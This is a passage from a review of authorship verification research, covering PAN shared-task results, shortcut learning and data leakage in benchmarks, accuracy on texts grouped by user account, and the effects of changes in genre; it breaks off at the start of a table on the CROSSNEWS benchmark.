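Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation in the Evaluation of Authorship Verification*, showed that even these scores were easy to match. Three of the paper's four authors also help to run PAN. Their verifier, BAFF ("Basic and Fairly Flawed"), counts character 3-grams in both texts and computes six standard measures of how much the counts differ. It adds the difference in average sentence length and passes the seven numbers to an off-the-shelf classifier. BAFF would have come second in 2015, third on the 2014 novels and first on the 2014 essays.

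BAFF did badly on other verification problems, which prompted a search for the reason. Its most important feature was a similarity measure that gives a 3-gram more weight the fewer documents contain it. BAFF counted those documents in the test set itself, which an investigator with a single case could not do. Accuracy on the 2015 data fell from 77% to 60% when the counts came from an unrelated collection of English texts instead.

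The data made this shortcut possible because hundreds of the 2015 problems came from only 15 stage plays by six authors, so two passages by one author often shared speakers' names and repeated phrases. Many of PAN's files also contained odd quotation marks, dashes and line breaks left over from file conversion, which could identify a text's source regardless of its author's style. Bevendorff and colleagues built a cleaner set of 274 problems from Project Gutenberg novels, with no author reused within a genre and period. The weighted similarity alone was right 57% of the time on this set, compared with 74% on the 2015 data. BAFF's other features still reached about 70%, so the simple counts did capture some style.

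The comparison slightly favors BAFF because its reported rank on the 2015 test data is that of the best of four classifiers, and the entrants couldn't choose a classifier this way. The worst of the four was 66% accurate. The analysis also didn't check whether the original entries had relied on the same quirks in the data. But it does show that the 2014 and 2015 tests couldn't distinguish a good verifier from one that exploited the test set.

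### Fan fiction, 2020 and 2021

When PAN returned to verification in 2020, the organisers had changed much of what the bias analysis criticised. They took the texts from fanfiction.net, a site where amateurs publish stories set in existing fictional worlds, called fandoms. The larger of two training sets held 276,000 pairs. The same-author pairs came from 41,000 writers and the different-author pairs from 250,000, with limits on how often any one writer or fandom could appear. The organisers also standardised punctuation and white space.

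Another criticism was that a program could learn from the test set as a whole. PAN's *Authorship Verification 2021* (2021) tells teams to solve each problem independently. However, the software received all the pairs in a single file, so the rule depended on the teams' cooperation.

The table gives the organisers' figures for the four rounds from 2020 to 2023. The baseline measures the cosine similarity between the two texts' character 4-gram counts. The overall score is the average of AUC, c@1, F1 and F0.5u, with the Brier measure included in the average from 2021 onwards.

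| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Fan fiction | Fan fiction | Essays, emails, text messages, memos | Essays, emails, interviews, speech transcripts |
| Test pairs | 16,900 | 19,999 | 10,478 | 9,656 |
| Test authors | 3,500 in same-author pairs, 12,000 in different-author pairs | All new | 56, all new | 56, new to the 2023 training set |
| Average length in characters | About 21,000 | About 21,000 | 600 (text messages) to 10,100 (essays) | 2,300 (emails) to 10,800 (essays) |
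| Best AUC | 0.969 | 0.987 | 0.598 | 0.616 |
| Baseline AUC | 0.780 | 0.796 | 0.546 | 0.516 |
| Best overall score | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.587 | 0.623 |
| Baseline overall score | 0.747 | 0.760 | 0.600 | 0.595 |

In 2020 the authors and fandoms in the test had all appeared in the training data, though the texts were new. Ten teams submitted 13 entries. AdHominem won, and Weerasinghe and Greenstadt's system, which used counted features, came second with 0.902. AdHominem left many hard pairs unanswered, as the rules allowed, which raised the suspicion that this explained its lead. The organisers rescored both systems without the pairs AdHominem had skipped, and AdHominem still led by 0.943 to 0.907.

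The 2021 test used only new authors and new fandoms. The same team won with an extended version of its network. A logistic regression on differences between counted features came third with an overall score of 0.933, 0.02 behind the winner. So a method that anyone can inspect was nearly as accurate as the network when the texts were long and of a single kind and there were plenty of training pairs.

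Three teams each entered one system trained on the large set and another trained on the small one. For all three, the large set gave the better result. Kestemont and colleagues point out that memorising particular authors can't explain this, because no test author appeared in the training data.

The organisers also ran some systems on both years' tests. Of the 13 that worked on both, 12 had a higher c@1 on the 2021 pairs, which supports the organisers' view that new authors and fandoms made the task no harder. These runs are better evidence than a comparison of the two years' entrants because they use the same systems, but the 2021 pairs may have been easier for some other reason.

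Brad and colleagues redivided PAN's data and found a drop in performance, but part of that drop may come from the mix of test pairs rather than from the new authors. In their easiest division, 6% of the different-author test pairs shared a fandom, compared with 24% in the hardest. Different-author pairs are harder to judge when they share a subject.

### Character names

Brad and colleagues studied their fine-tuned BERT verifier with Integrated Gradients, a technique that estimates how much each input word contributed to a model's answer. When the test fandoms had appeared in training, characters' names such as "Serena" and "Russell" often had the most influence. A model trained without the test fandoms relied on names less.

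In PAN's large training set, every same-author pair joined stories from two different fandoms, while some different-author pairs came from a single fandom. A verifier could therefore learn, from character names alone and without regard to style, that two stories about the same characters were by different people. This rule can't account for the high scores in 2021, because the two texts in every test pair that year came from different fandoms.

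Replacing the names with placeholders helped a little within fan fiction too. When models trained on the small set were tested on new authors and fandoms, BERT's overall score rose from 81.7 to 83.1, and the score of a version that reads words character by character rose from 71.0 to 73.6.

The gain from removing names from the training data was larger on Reddit posts about the darknet, which are about a ninth as long as the fan fiction. On these posts, the fan-fiction model's AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.86, and its c@1 rose from 0.56 to 0.65, where random guessing would score 0.5. The model ranked the Reddit pairs fairly well in both cases, but the threshold that suited fan fiction was wrong for forum posts, and removing names corrected part of that error.

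### Essays, emails and speech, 2022 and 2023

For 2022 the organisers moved to the Aston 100 Idiolects Corpus, a collection of writing and speech from 112 native English speakers aged 18 to 22. They put 56 people in the training set and the other 56 in the test set (Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues, 2022, *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022*). The two texts in every pair were of different kinds, most often an email and a text message. Single messages are very short, so the organisers joined consecutive ones into samples of at least 500 characters for text messages and 2,000 for emails. They also replaced the names of people and places with placeholder tags, which removed the cue that BERT had relied on.

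The seven entries did little better than chance, and the baseline finished ahead of all of them on the overall score. Stamatatos and colleagues take this as a sign that traditional features may still beat pretrained language models on hard cases. But the baseline's lead may instead come from its lopsided answers. It answered "same author" for 9,199 pairs and "different authors" for 17, and left the rest undecided.

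On a balanced test, a program that ignored the texts and gave every pair a score of 0.51 would average 0.594 across the five measures (AUC 0.5, c@1 0.5, F1 0.67, F0.5u 0.56 and Brier measure 0.75). That is almost as high as the baseline's average and higher than the best entry's, which was 0.587. The ranking of that round therefore means very little, and AUC is more useful. The best entry, which combined a pretrained language model with features such as parts of speech and punctuation, had an AUC of 0.598, compared with 0.546 for the baseline.

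The 2023 round paired speech with writing, using essays, emails, interviews and transcripts of people talking about pictures. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2023* (Stamatatos, Kredens and colleagues, 2023) includes a same-author pair that shows the difficulty. In the interview, a student rambles about porridge and pancakes, with "erm" and "like" in almost every sentence. In the emails, the same student politely confirms the time and place of a meeting. The two texts share hardly any visible habits.

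Eleven teams submitted 27 runs. The best AUC was 0.616, which is too high because the winning team had added the 2022 training data to its own, and that data contained the essay and email pairs of the 2023 test. The winner's overall score was 0.888 on those pairs and between 0.535 and 0.619 on the other five combinations of text types. Weighted by the number of pairs, those five average about 0.56, which is lower than the overall score a system would get by giving every pair a score of 0.51. The second-placed team hadn't used the 2022 data, and its best run averages about 0.61 on the same five combinations. Another run by that team had the best AUC without the leaked pairs, 0.595.

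On average across the teams, pairs that mixed speech with writing were harder than pairs of two spoken or two written texts. The leaked answers exaggerate the gap for writing because they affect the essay and email pairs, the only ones with two written texts. They don't affect the pairs of interviews and transcripts.

### Why the fan fiction scores did not carry over

The best evidence comes from the organisers' rerun of the top three 2021 systems on the 2022 pairs, without retraining. Their AUCs, which had been between 0.97 and 0.99, fell to 0.51, 0.54 and 0.49. The 2021 winner answered "same author" for only 10 of the 10,478 pairs, although half were same-author pairs.

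The systems almost always answered "different authors" because they used a threshold learned from stories. An email and an essay by one person differ more than two stories by one person do, so almost every pair fell below that threshold. But the systems' AUCs were also close to 0.5, so they could no longer rank the pairs either.

Verifying authorship across fan fiction fandoms is probably easier than across different types of text, such as essays and text messages. A person who writes a Harry Potter story and then a Star Wars story changes the characters and the setting, but still writes narrative prose with dialogue, at similar length and for similar readers. Habits of punctuating speech, describing characters and opening paragraphs can stay the same. An essay and a text message to a parent have different purposes and readers, and most writers follow the conventions of each. A model trained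 only on stories has not learned to discount those conventions. In 2021 the organisers asked whether verification across fandoms was "simply too easy", and suggested that fandoms may not differ much from one another.

Text length does not fully explain the low scores. Short texts are harder for every method, and samples of text messages averaged about 600 characters, perhaps 110 words. But the best AUC was 0.59 on pairs of essays and emails, which are much longer, and 0.61 on pairs of emails and text messages.

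The shortage of training authors may matter more. The 2022 and 2023 entrants trained on mixed kinds of text, yet their best AUCs were only about 0.6. Their training data came from 56 people, while the fan fiction entrants had writing by many thousands. Every pair in both rounds mixed two kinds of text, so PAN's results can't separate the effect of genre from the effect of having so few authors. Testing pairs of emails from the same group of students would have helped separate them. Kiefer and colleagues returned to this problem in 2026 with experiments on genre and time, using a different corpus.

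The later rounds also shared a flaw with the 2015 round. Their roughly 10,000 test pairs came from only 56 authors, so the same people appear repeatedly and the results are less certain than they would be with that many independent pairs. A few students with unusual writing habits could noticeably shift the scores.

Neither set of scores shows how well a verifier would do on an unknown writer. The 0.987 came from long stories by hobby writers, and the 0.6 from texts by students of similar age, where the two texts in a pair were always of different kinds. Real cases can resemble either. Stamatatos and colleagues note that investigators can't always find undisputed writing of the same kind as the text in question, so the harder rounds are the more cautious guide for them.

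### PAN since 2023

PAN hasn't run the same-author task on pairs of human texts since 2023. Its 2025 tasks were detecting AI-generated text, rewriting toxic text, finding where the author changes within a document, and detecting plagiarism in generated text (Bevendorff, 2026, *Overview of PAN 2025*). The 2026 edition has five tasks, with text watermarking replacing the toxic-text task and a new task on detecting reasoning trajectories, the step-by-step working that leads to an answer (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of PAN 2026*).

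In the current PAN programme, the task closest to verification is *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026), in which entrants must find, sentence by sentence, where the writer changes within a document. Their programs have far less text per writer than those in the fan fiction task had, but the writers share a document, so the programs rarely face the change of genre that the 2022 and 2023 entries failed to handle.

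## Accuracy on texts grouped by user account

People trying to trace an anonymous writer online mostly have comments, reviews and forum posts, which are far shorter than PAN's fan fiction. Between 2019 and 2026, seven studies tested neural models on such texts, counting two texts as having the same author if they came from the same account. On tests where guessing would be right half the time, the best models judged 73% to 85% of pairs correctly. Most AUCs were between 0.8 and 0.94, well above the 0.6 on PAN's student texts but below the 0.97 to 0.99 on its fan fiction.

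The seven scores aren't directly comparable because each team chose its own users and paired their texts differently, and these choices can change a score as much as using a better model can.

### Scores from 2019 to 2022

Boenninghoff, Hessler and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Authorship Verification in Social Media via Attention-based Similarity Learning*, gathered nine million Amazon reviews. They drew equal numbers of four kinds of review pairs, combining same or different authors with same or different product categories. An early version of AdHominem misjudged 14.7% of the test pairs. Three methods based on counted features misjudged between 27% and 33%, and the impostors method did worst.

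The error rate was only 0.8% on the 21% of pairs whose distance fell outside the network's two margins, but most of these were easy pairs. Among pairs of reviews of products from different categories, 36% of those written by two people fell outside the margins, compared with only 13% of those written by one person. An investigator with two texts by one person on unrelated subjects would rarely get such a clear answer.

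In *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary*, Zhu and Jurgens (2021) used reviews by Amazon users who had reviewed products in at least two categories, and cut each review to 100 tokens. For each user they drew six same-author pairs and six random different-author pairs. In half the pairs of each kind, both reviews covered products in the same category. A Siamese network built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, classified 82.9% of the pairs correctly, compared with 73.3% for a retrained AdHominem. On Reddit, where each user's ten posts came from ten different forums, the RoBERTa network's accuracy was 73.0%.

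*Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) tested the LUAR model on search rather than on pairs of texts. The tests used only accounts with at least 100 comments or reviews, and compared bundles of 16 texts rather than single ones. For Amazon, they split the reviews of each of 35,000 held-out accounts in half, then used one half to search for the other among all 35,000 accounts. LUAR placed the right account in the first eight results 83% of the time, compared with 32% for a simple comparison of word frequencies. On Reddit the figures were 66% and 10%.

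*VeriDark* (Manolache, Brad and colleagues, 2022) uses posts from the forums of two defunct dark-web markets, Silk Road and Agora, and from a Reddit forum about such markets. Dark-web sites are those that people can reach only through anonymity software such as Tor. The researchers paired up each author's posts until none were left, then added an equal number of random pairs by different authors from the same forum. BERT, fine-tuned separately for each forum, had an AUC of 0.94 on Agora, 0.91 on Silk Road and 0.84 on Reddit. The same model trained on PAN's long fan fiction stories reached only 0.73 or 0.74 on all three.

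### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Four years later, Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, fine-tuned seven neural models on 50,000 random pairs from each of several sources, including single Reddit comments of more than 20 words. LUAR still had the highest AUC on Reddit (0.84) and Amazon (0.91). Gram2vec, which compares more than 600 counts of grammatical features, function words and punctuation marks, reached 0.63 on Reddit and 0.71 on Amazon.

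Their own method is meant to keep the explanations that counted features make possible. It starts from the Gram2vec similarity of the two texts, which lies between −1 and 1, and adds a correction that a neural network predicts. With LUAR as the network, the method had an AUC of 0.80 on Reddit and 0.90 on Amazon, so it lost little accuracy.

It is less clear how much of a verdict the counted features explain. In one worked example, two fan fiction passages by the same author score 0.20 on these features, and the correction of 0.82 raises the total to 1.02, above the 0.5 threshold for a same-author verdict. Zeng and colleagues calculate that the counted features account for 0.59 of this verdict. That seems high, because the features alone would have given a verdict of different authors.

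Israeli, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Million Authors Corpus*, collected long passages that editors added to Wikipedia in 60 languages. Like LUAR's developers, they treated the task as a search. For each author, they chose the two passages least alike in content and used one to look for the other. On English article pages, the better of two models trained for the task ranked the right passage first 36% of the time. BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share, did so 30% of the time.

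GerAV, the German benchmark, is the most recent of the seven. Kiefer and colleagues drew pairs from Twitter at random, from Reddit within one of 14 broad topics, from Reddit across two topics, and from whole Reddit profiles. Their best fine-tuned model, Gemma 3, averaged an F1 of 0.83 over the test sets. The best of the older methods, a multilingual style embedding that hadn't been trained on German, scored 0.74. Gemma was 0.16 above the floor of 0.67, and the embedding was about 0.07 above it.

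Gemma beat GPT-5 by 0.08 in F1 but only 0.03 in accuracy. Because the pairs were balanced, GPT-5 must have missed more true matches than Gemma, and it probably raised fewer false ones. The gap may therefore be smaller than the F1 scores suggest for an investigator who fears accusing the wrong person.

The table gives each corpus's size, its entry requirement, and the scores of the best model and a simpler or untuned alternative. "Top 1" is the share of searches that ranked the right author first, and "top 8" is the share that ranked them in the first eight.

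| Study and texts | Accounts | Minimum | Measure | Best model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boenninghoff and colleagues, Amazon | 784,649 | 80 tokens | Accuracy | 85.3% | 72.9% (counted features) |
| Zhu and Jurgens, Amazon | 128,945 | 50 words | Accuracy | 82.9% | 67.1% (counted features) |
| Zhu and Jurgens, Reddit | 55,368 | 50 words | Accuracy | 73.0% | 71.0% (RoBERTa reading both texts together) |
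| Rivera Soto and colleagues, Amazon | 135,000 | 100 reviews per account | Top 8 | 83% | 32% (word frequencies) |
| Rivera Soto and colleagues, Reddit | 1 million in training | 100 comments per account | Top 8 | 66% | 10% (word frequencies) |
| Manolache and colleagues, Agora | 12,159 | 200 characters | AUC | 0.94 | 0.74 (fan fiction training) |
| Manolache and colleagues, Silk Road | 30,206 | 200 characters | AUC | 0.91 | 0.73 (fan fiction training) |
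| Manolache and colleagues, Reddit | 17,879 | 200 characters | AUC | 0.84 | 0.73 (fan fiction training) |
| Zeng and colleagues, Amazon | 10,000 test pairs | 20 words | AUC | 0.91 | 0.71 (counted features) |
| Zeng and colleagues, Reddit | 10,000 test pairs | 20 words | AUC | 0.84 | 0.63 (counted features) |
| Israeli and colleagues, English Wikipedia | 618,760 | 100 words | Top 1 | 36% | 30% (shared words) |
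| Kiefer and colleagues, German Reddit and Twitter | 47,816 | 25 words | F1 | 0.83 | 0.74 (style embedding) |

### Text length and texts per account

Longer texts make the task easier. AdHominem got 85.3% of pairs right in its developers' test and 73.3% in Zhu and Jurgens's test. Both teams used Amazon reviews and took half of their pairs from within a single product category, but the reviews in the developers' test averaged 282 tokens, while Zhu and Jurgens cut theirs off at 100. Length is the most likely reason for most of the 12-point gap. Some of it may come from Zhu and Jurgens's retraining of the model, since a team rarely tunes a rival's network as carefully as its own.

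Kiefer and colleagues measured the effect of text length within a single test set by sorting the pairs by length. F1 rose with length for almost every model they plotted, and the older methods came close to 1.0 at about 900 words. Joining an account's posts into two long texts, which averaged 326 words, raised accuracy by about 0.09 compared with using single posts.

In a short text, a single writing habit can change the model's result. Boenninghoff and colleagues describe two reviews of about 60 tokens each, by an author who likes to write "&" for "and". AdHominem put them at a distance of 1.60, under its threshold of 2, and correctly matched them. When the researchers spelled out "and" in one review, the distance rose to 2.30 and the model wrongly attributed the reviews to different authors. In a longer review by someone else, replacing "cuz" and "w/" with standard spellings raised the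 distance only from 1.66 to 1.68.

LUAR's search results depend on comparing 16 texts at a time from accounts that had posted at least 100, so they are weak evidence about someone who has written five comments. A few prolific users can also dominate a test that doesn't limit pairs per account. The Agora test set's 219,171 pairs come from only 5% of the forum's 12,159 authors, or about 600 people, who average 180 same-author pairs each. GerAV avoids this by limiting pairs per author, and the Wikipedia experiments use a single pair per author in each language.

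### Topic

Models were less accurate on Reddit than on Amazon in every study that tested both. One reason is that Amazon reviewers keep writing about the same subjects. In LUAR's tests, a method that used only word frequencies, which mostly reflect topic, found the right account three times as often on Amazon as on Reddit. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned an embedding model designed to compare meaning rather than style. Its AUC was 0.86 on Amazon and 0.66 on Reddit, while LUAR's fell only from 0.91 to 0.84.

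On the fan fiction, the meaning-based model scored 0.90, slightly higher than LUAR, possibly because of how the researchers built the pairs. They cut stories into paragraphs and drew two texts per author, but their evaluation set has 20,695 stories by 14,311 authors, so at least 55% of those authors must have only one story. Unless the researchers removed these authors, many same-author pairs are two paragraphs of the same story, with the same characters. The fan fiction passages in their worked example are both about someone trapped in a mirror, so they probably come from one story. I would therefore put little weight on the fan fiction scores.

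Shared names cause a similar problem on the dark web. Manolache and colleagues examined individual verdicts, and in one BERT correctly matched two posts that name the same vendor, drug and country. Two customers of that vendor could have written posts just as similar. BERT also wrongly matched two authors who both used strings of exclamation marks and wrote "u" for "you".

Still, the models don't rely on topic alone. Zhu and Jurgens masked every content word in their Amazon reviews, leaving only function words, punctuation and the gaps between them, and their network's AUC fell only from 0.909 to 0.858. When they masked the function words instead, it was 0.870. GerAV has one test set where the two texts in each pair share a topic and another where their topics differ, and F1 was on average 0.06 lower on the second. Broad topic doesn't help a model in either set, because it doesn't distinguish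 same-author pairs from different-author pairs, but two posts by one person on the same topic can still share finer details of subject.

Training on varied topics seems to help a model work on new sources. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that LUAR trained on Reddit ranked the right Amazon account in its top eight 69% of the time, while LUAR trained on Amazon did so for Reddit accounts 24% of the time. They attribute the difference to both Reddit's range of topics and the size of its training set. Size probably explains much of it, because a model trained on a Reddit set cut to 100,000 accounts did no better on fan fiction than the Amazon model (about 37% and 36%).

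The Wikipedia results show the risk of training on narrow data. Israeli and colleagues trained their models only on article pages, and neither model beat BM25 on discussion and user pages. When the two passages came from different types of page, BM25 found the matching passage 15% of the time, and the trained models found it 13% and 14% of the time. When the passages were in different languages, the best model found it 9% of the time. GerAV has no pairs that cross genres or platforms.

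### How the choice of different-author pairs moves a score

A test gets harder as more of its different-author pairs share a topic. Boenninghoff and colleagues published error rates for each kind of pair, so readers can calculate what their accuracy would have been with other different-author pairs. This calculation keeps the same-author pairs, trained models and thresholds the same.

| Different-author pairs | AdHominem | Best counted-feature method | Impostors method |
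|---|---|---|---|
| All from different product categories | 88.2% | 75.9% | 71.1% |
| Half and half, as published | 85.3% | 72.9% | 66.7% |
| All from the same category | 82.4% | 69.8% | 62.2% |

The choice makes a difference of about six points for AdHominem and nine for the impostors method. Even the test in the bottom row is fairly easy, because product categories are broad and two reviews in the same category seldom discuss the same item.

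*Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) used closer matches in an experiment on Twitter. The researchers gave a language model 20 older tweets by a user, then tested whether it could tell 20 newer tweets by that user from 20 that other people had posted in the same period. They chose the other people's tweets in five ways: at random, by similarity to the user's own tweets, or from the user's followers, the accounts the user followed, or mutual follows. They chose the users by random draw, recent activity or total number of tweets.

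Accuracy changed by an average of 17 percentage points across five models when the other people's tweets were selected differently, and by 6 points when the users were selected differently. Each setting had only 50 users, so some of this variation is chance, but chance should affect both figures. The models are old, and stronger ones may vary less, but the accuracy of GPT-4, the best of the five with an average F1 of 0.845, still changed by 15 points.

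Huang and colleagues computed verification scores for the multilingual AuthBench over all non-matching pairs of a query and a candidate in the test pool, which covers ten languages. If the test pool has the same mix of languages as the whole benchmark, about 87% of random pairs join texts in different languages. A model can reject those pairs by language alone, without comparing style. That helps to explain why the verification scores were so much better than the search results, and how a general-purpose Llama model with no training in authorship could be the best verifier.

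Random pairs suit comparisons with an arbitrary stranger's text. But a suspect usually comes to notice because they share a forum, a workplace or an interest with the anonymous writer, and similar pairs better represent that situation. Of the balanced pair tests above, the Amazon tests by Boenninghoff and colleagues and by Zhu and Jurgens, and the Reddit tests in GerAV, control for topic at least in part. The dark-web pairs are random, but everyone in them posted on the same forum.

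### Human readers

None of the seven studies asked people to judge the pairs the models judged, so it is unknown whether a careful reader would score above or below an F1 of 0.83. Kiefer and colleagues say that the field generally lacks human evaluation, which they consider necessary before software replaces expert judgment. This gap matters in practice because German federal police already use expert text comparison in criminal cases.

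The nearest evidence is a small survey by Davoudi and colleagues, which asked 19 Twitter users how likely they would be to write each tweet in a list. Two of the tweets were the user's own, included as an attention check. Seven of the 19 failed to rate both of their own tweets as probably or definitely theirs. This is weak evidence of how well people recognise style, because the survey described all the tweets as AI-generated and some participants may have been careless.

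### Accounts and people

In all seven studies, the writer of a same-author pair usually wrote both texts under the same name, on the same site, for the same readers, and had no reason to make them look different. Someone with a public account and a secret one may write differently in each, but data grouped by user account contains no labelled examples of such pairs. Manolache and colleagues expect these pairs to be more common on the dark web, where users care more about privacy and vendors often run several accounts.

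Some labels are wrong because the account's owner didn't write the text. Israeli and colleagues removed very long additions to Wikipedia to avoid translated articles, but they couldn't rule out passages that editors had copied from elsewhere.

Datasets grouped by user account leave out people who try to hide, almost by design. Boenninghoff and colleagues saw it as an advantage that hardly any Amazon reviewers disguise their style, because disguise would have complicated their analysis of topic. An account also needs at least two texts to form a same-author pair, so a whistleblower who opens an account and posts only once can't appear in such a pair.

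VeriDark comes closest to testing whether authorship judgments carry over from a hidden setting to an open one. The researchers trained a classifier on comments in Reddit's darknet forum by its ten most active users who had also posted elsewhere on the site. It identified the right user for 84.6% of new darknet comments and 81.2% of comments in unrelated forums. But these users had the same account name in both places, so they hadn't tried to keep their activity separate.

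## When genre, time or writing tools change

Most user-grouped tests pair texts from a single site, but an investigator may have a signed article and an anonymous post, or a blog from 2012 and a complaint from last month. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. It can lie between the two texts in a pair, or between a verifier's training data and the texts it is later used on. The PAN rounds that paired different types of text had too few training authors to isolate the effect of genre. AVShift, the German corpus from a fan fiction site, has thousands of writers, and Kiefer and colleagues designed it to vary genre, time and era separately.

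### The design of AVShift

The researchers followed links from the general chat section of the site's forum to users' profiles and collected what those people had posted elsewhere on the site. The corpus holds forum posts, stories, and reviews of other people's stories. The texts date from 2004 to 2025. Because the same people wrote in two or three genres on one site, a drop in accuracy between genres can't come from a change of platform.

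One user's texts show how much the genres differ. In a forum post, the user describes a huge caterpillar that fell from the ceiling and ends with "xD", a laughing face. In a review of someone else's story, the same user greets the author and recommends more paragraph breaks. The user's own story, written in solemn literary prose, follows Megatron, a Transformers character, through dark corridors.

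Kiefer and colleagues drew more than 150,000 pairs, half of them same-author pairs. Six datasets cover the possible combinations of genres, and a seventh mixes all six. They compared seven methods and reported the best of each kind in detail:

- Gemma 4, a Google language model with 31 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on labelled pairs.
- The multilingual style embedding that was the best older method on GerAV. They left the embedding unchanged and set only its threshold.
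- XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, which they trained on differences in more than 4,000 counted features.

### Changing the genre

The table gives the best F1 for each combination. The last column comes from a second test with 500 words per text and 3,640 pairs per dataset. The F1 floor is 0.67 throughout.

| Texts in each pair | Pairs | Average words per text | Best F1 | Best F1 with length and data equalised |
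|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviews | 22,228 | 184 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Two story chapters | 40,320 | 1,358 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Two forum posts | 15,272 | 173 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Review and forum post | 18,490 | 179 | 0.77 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Review and story | 26,090 | 786 | Below 0.77 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Story and forum post | 32,580 | 787 | Below 0.77 | 0.67–0.68 |

On the full data, the fine-tuned Gemma had the highest F1 for every combination. The same model with a linguistic prompt and no fine-tuning averaged only 0.64.

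Reviews were the easiest genre even though story chapters are seven times as long, so genre can matter more than length. Kiefer and colleagues conclude that reviews carry the most consistent signal of who wrote them. Subject matter may also make reviews easier to match. Two reviews by one person had to discuss different stories, but both stories could be about the same fictional world, and the researchers chose to keep topic words in the texts. Someone who reviews only Transformers stories would be recognisable by subject as well as by style.

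Models generally scored lower when they were trained on a different genre from the one they were tested on. Gemma's F1 on reviews dropped by about 0.2, close to the 0.67 floor, when its training pairs were stories or forum posts. Forum posts were an exception. Models trained on reviews or stories scored higher on them than a model trained on forum posts did. The forum set is the smallest of the six, which may be part of the reason.

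Training on mixed data recovered much of the lost performance. The Gemma model trained on all six genre combinations was the best model on forum posts and on all three cross-genre sets. On the cross-genre sets, it beat even the models trained on the same combination they were tested on. It scored 0.77 on pairs of a review and a forum post, almost as high as the best score on pairs of forum posts. Kiefer and colleagues had found something similar on GerAV, where models trained on a mix of sources matched or beat models trained specifically on pairs with different topics. Mixed data probably helps because it leads a model to learn cues that work for every kind of pair, rather than cues that work for only one.

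The equalised test limits this advice, because with 3,640 pairs per dataset, mixed training no longer helped and no family of methods led. The embedding was best on reviews and stories and XGBoost on forum posts, but Gemma was close enough behind that the differences weren't statistically significant. The most likely cause is the smaller amount of training data, since Gemma's F1 on reviews fell from 0.89 to at most 0.86 even though the researchers had made the reviews longer. The embedding depends less on training data because it needs labelled pairs only to set its threshold. GerAV's experiments on training size also support this explanation.

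Cross-genre scores in the equalised test were at the floor, so the F1 results are no evidence that any method could judge those pairs. This supports the suspicion that PAN's cross-genre entrants lacked training data as much as a good method. The cross-genre task becomes feasible with tens of thousands of training pairs, though a verifier with an F1 of 0.77 on a balanced test still makes many mistakes.

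### Habits that carry over between genres

To find out which writing habits survive a change of genre, Kiefer and colleagues computed a stability score for each counted feature f:

Stability(f) = 1 − σ_within(f) / (σ_between(f) + ε)

Here σ_within is how much one author's value of the feature varies across genres, and σ_between is how much the value varies between authors. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

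Suppose that authors' rates of double exclamation marks typically differ by 4 per 1,000 words, and that one author's rate typically changes by 1 between genres. The stability is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, so the feature is a good clue to the author. If authors' average text lengths differ by 200 words but one author's reviews and story chapters differ by 500, the stability is 1 − 500/200 = −1.5, and length is a better clue to the genre than to the author. A stability of zero means that a person varies as much between genres as people differ from one another.

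The scores ranged from −1.70 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.22, and 80% of the features scored above zero. Among the most stable were repeated exclamation marks and pairs of function words, such as "aber in" ("but in") and "so als" ("as if"). Text length and many four-character sequences were among the least stable. Several of these sequences come from German past-tense verbs, such as "hatt" from "hatte" ("had"). Stories usually use the past tense, so counting these sequences mostly detects stories. Character n-grams are a strong baseline when both texts are of the same genre, but many of them cause verification errors when the genres differ.

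Few features were reliable for every change of genre. Of the 100 most stable features for one pair of genres, between 5 and 27 were also among the 100 most stable for another pair. Habits that reliably link a person's emails to their letters may therefore not link their letters to their text messages.

The average stability for each pair of genres only roughly predicts the verifiers' results. Stability was highest between reviews and forum posts (0.31), which was also the easiest cross-genre pairing for the verifiers. It was lowest between reviews and stories (−0.06), but the verifiers did better on that pairing than on stories and forum posts, where stability was 0.19. The researchers computed the scores from each author's combined texts, so a habit can look stable there but be too rare to show up in a single 180-word post.

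### One author, several styles

A verifier designed for one style per person will make mistakes if people have several. In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 40,000 authors drawn equally from Reddit, novels, mailing-list emails and Wikipedia. Each author had at least 100 texts of 100 words or more. The researchers converted every text to a style embedding and fitted one to seven clusters to each author's embeddings, choosing the number that best predicted other texts by the same author.

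A single cluster best described 21% of the authors, while 61% needed two to four clusters and 18% needed five or more. With all six style representations the researchers used, describing authors this way placed the right author among the top eight candidates more often than the usual methods did. Those methods compare a new text with each candidate's nearest text or with the average of all the candidate's texts. If someone writes curt emails and chatty forum posts, the average is a style they never use.

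The clusters might reflect topics instead of styles. Yadav and colleagues doubt it, because the improvement also appeared with two embeddings designed to resist topic cues.

Two texts alone can't show how many styles a person has, so a large difference between them could mean two people or one person writing in two settings. Having more texts known to be by the same author helps. With ten texts per author, the best number of clusters already averaged more than two, and it stopped rising at about 20 texts.

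Yadav and colleagues found that in genres with strong norms, authors were most distinctive in the parts that allow more freedom. They had expected people to adapt their style when replying to someone else's message, but found no such change.

### News articles and tweets

Journalists are useful for testing verifiers across genres because they sign their articles and often post on Twitter under their own names. *CROSSNEWS* (Ma, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduces an English benchmark of journalists' articles and tweets. For training, the researchers matched the names on news articles to Wikidata entries for journalists with Twitter accounts, yielding 2,260 people, 65,589 articles and over a million tweets. Annotators checked 300 of the journalists by hand, and the researchers estimate from these checks that 93.6% of the automatic links are correct.

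The test set is cleaner. It contains 100 articles and 100 tweets from each of 500 journalists at the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Times of India*, whose Twitter accounts the researchers found by hand. They joined tweets into samples of at least 500 characters, then drew 20,000 balanced pairs for each combination of text types. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of four methods judged correctly. The first two methods were trained on pairs of the same type as the test pairs.

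| Method | Two articles | Two tweet samples | Article and tweet sample |
|---|---|---|---|
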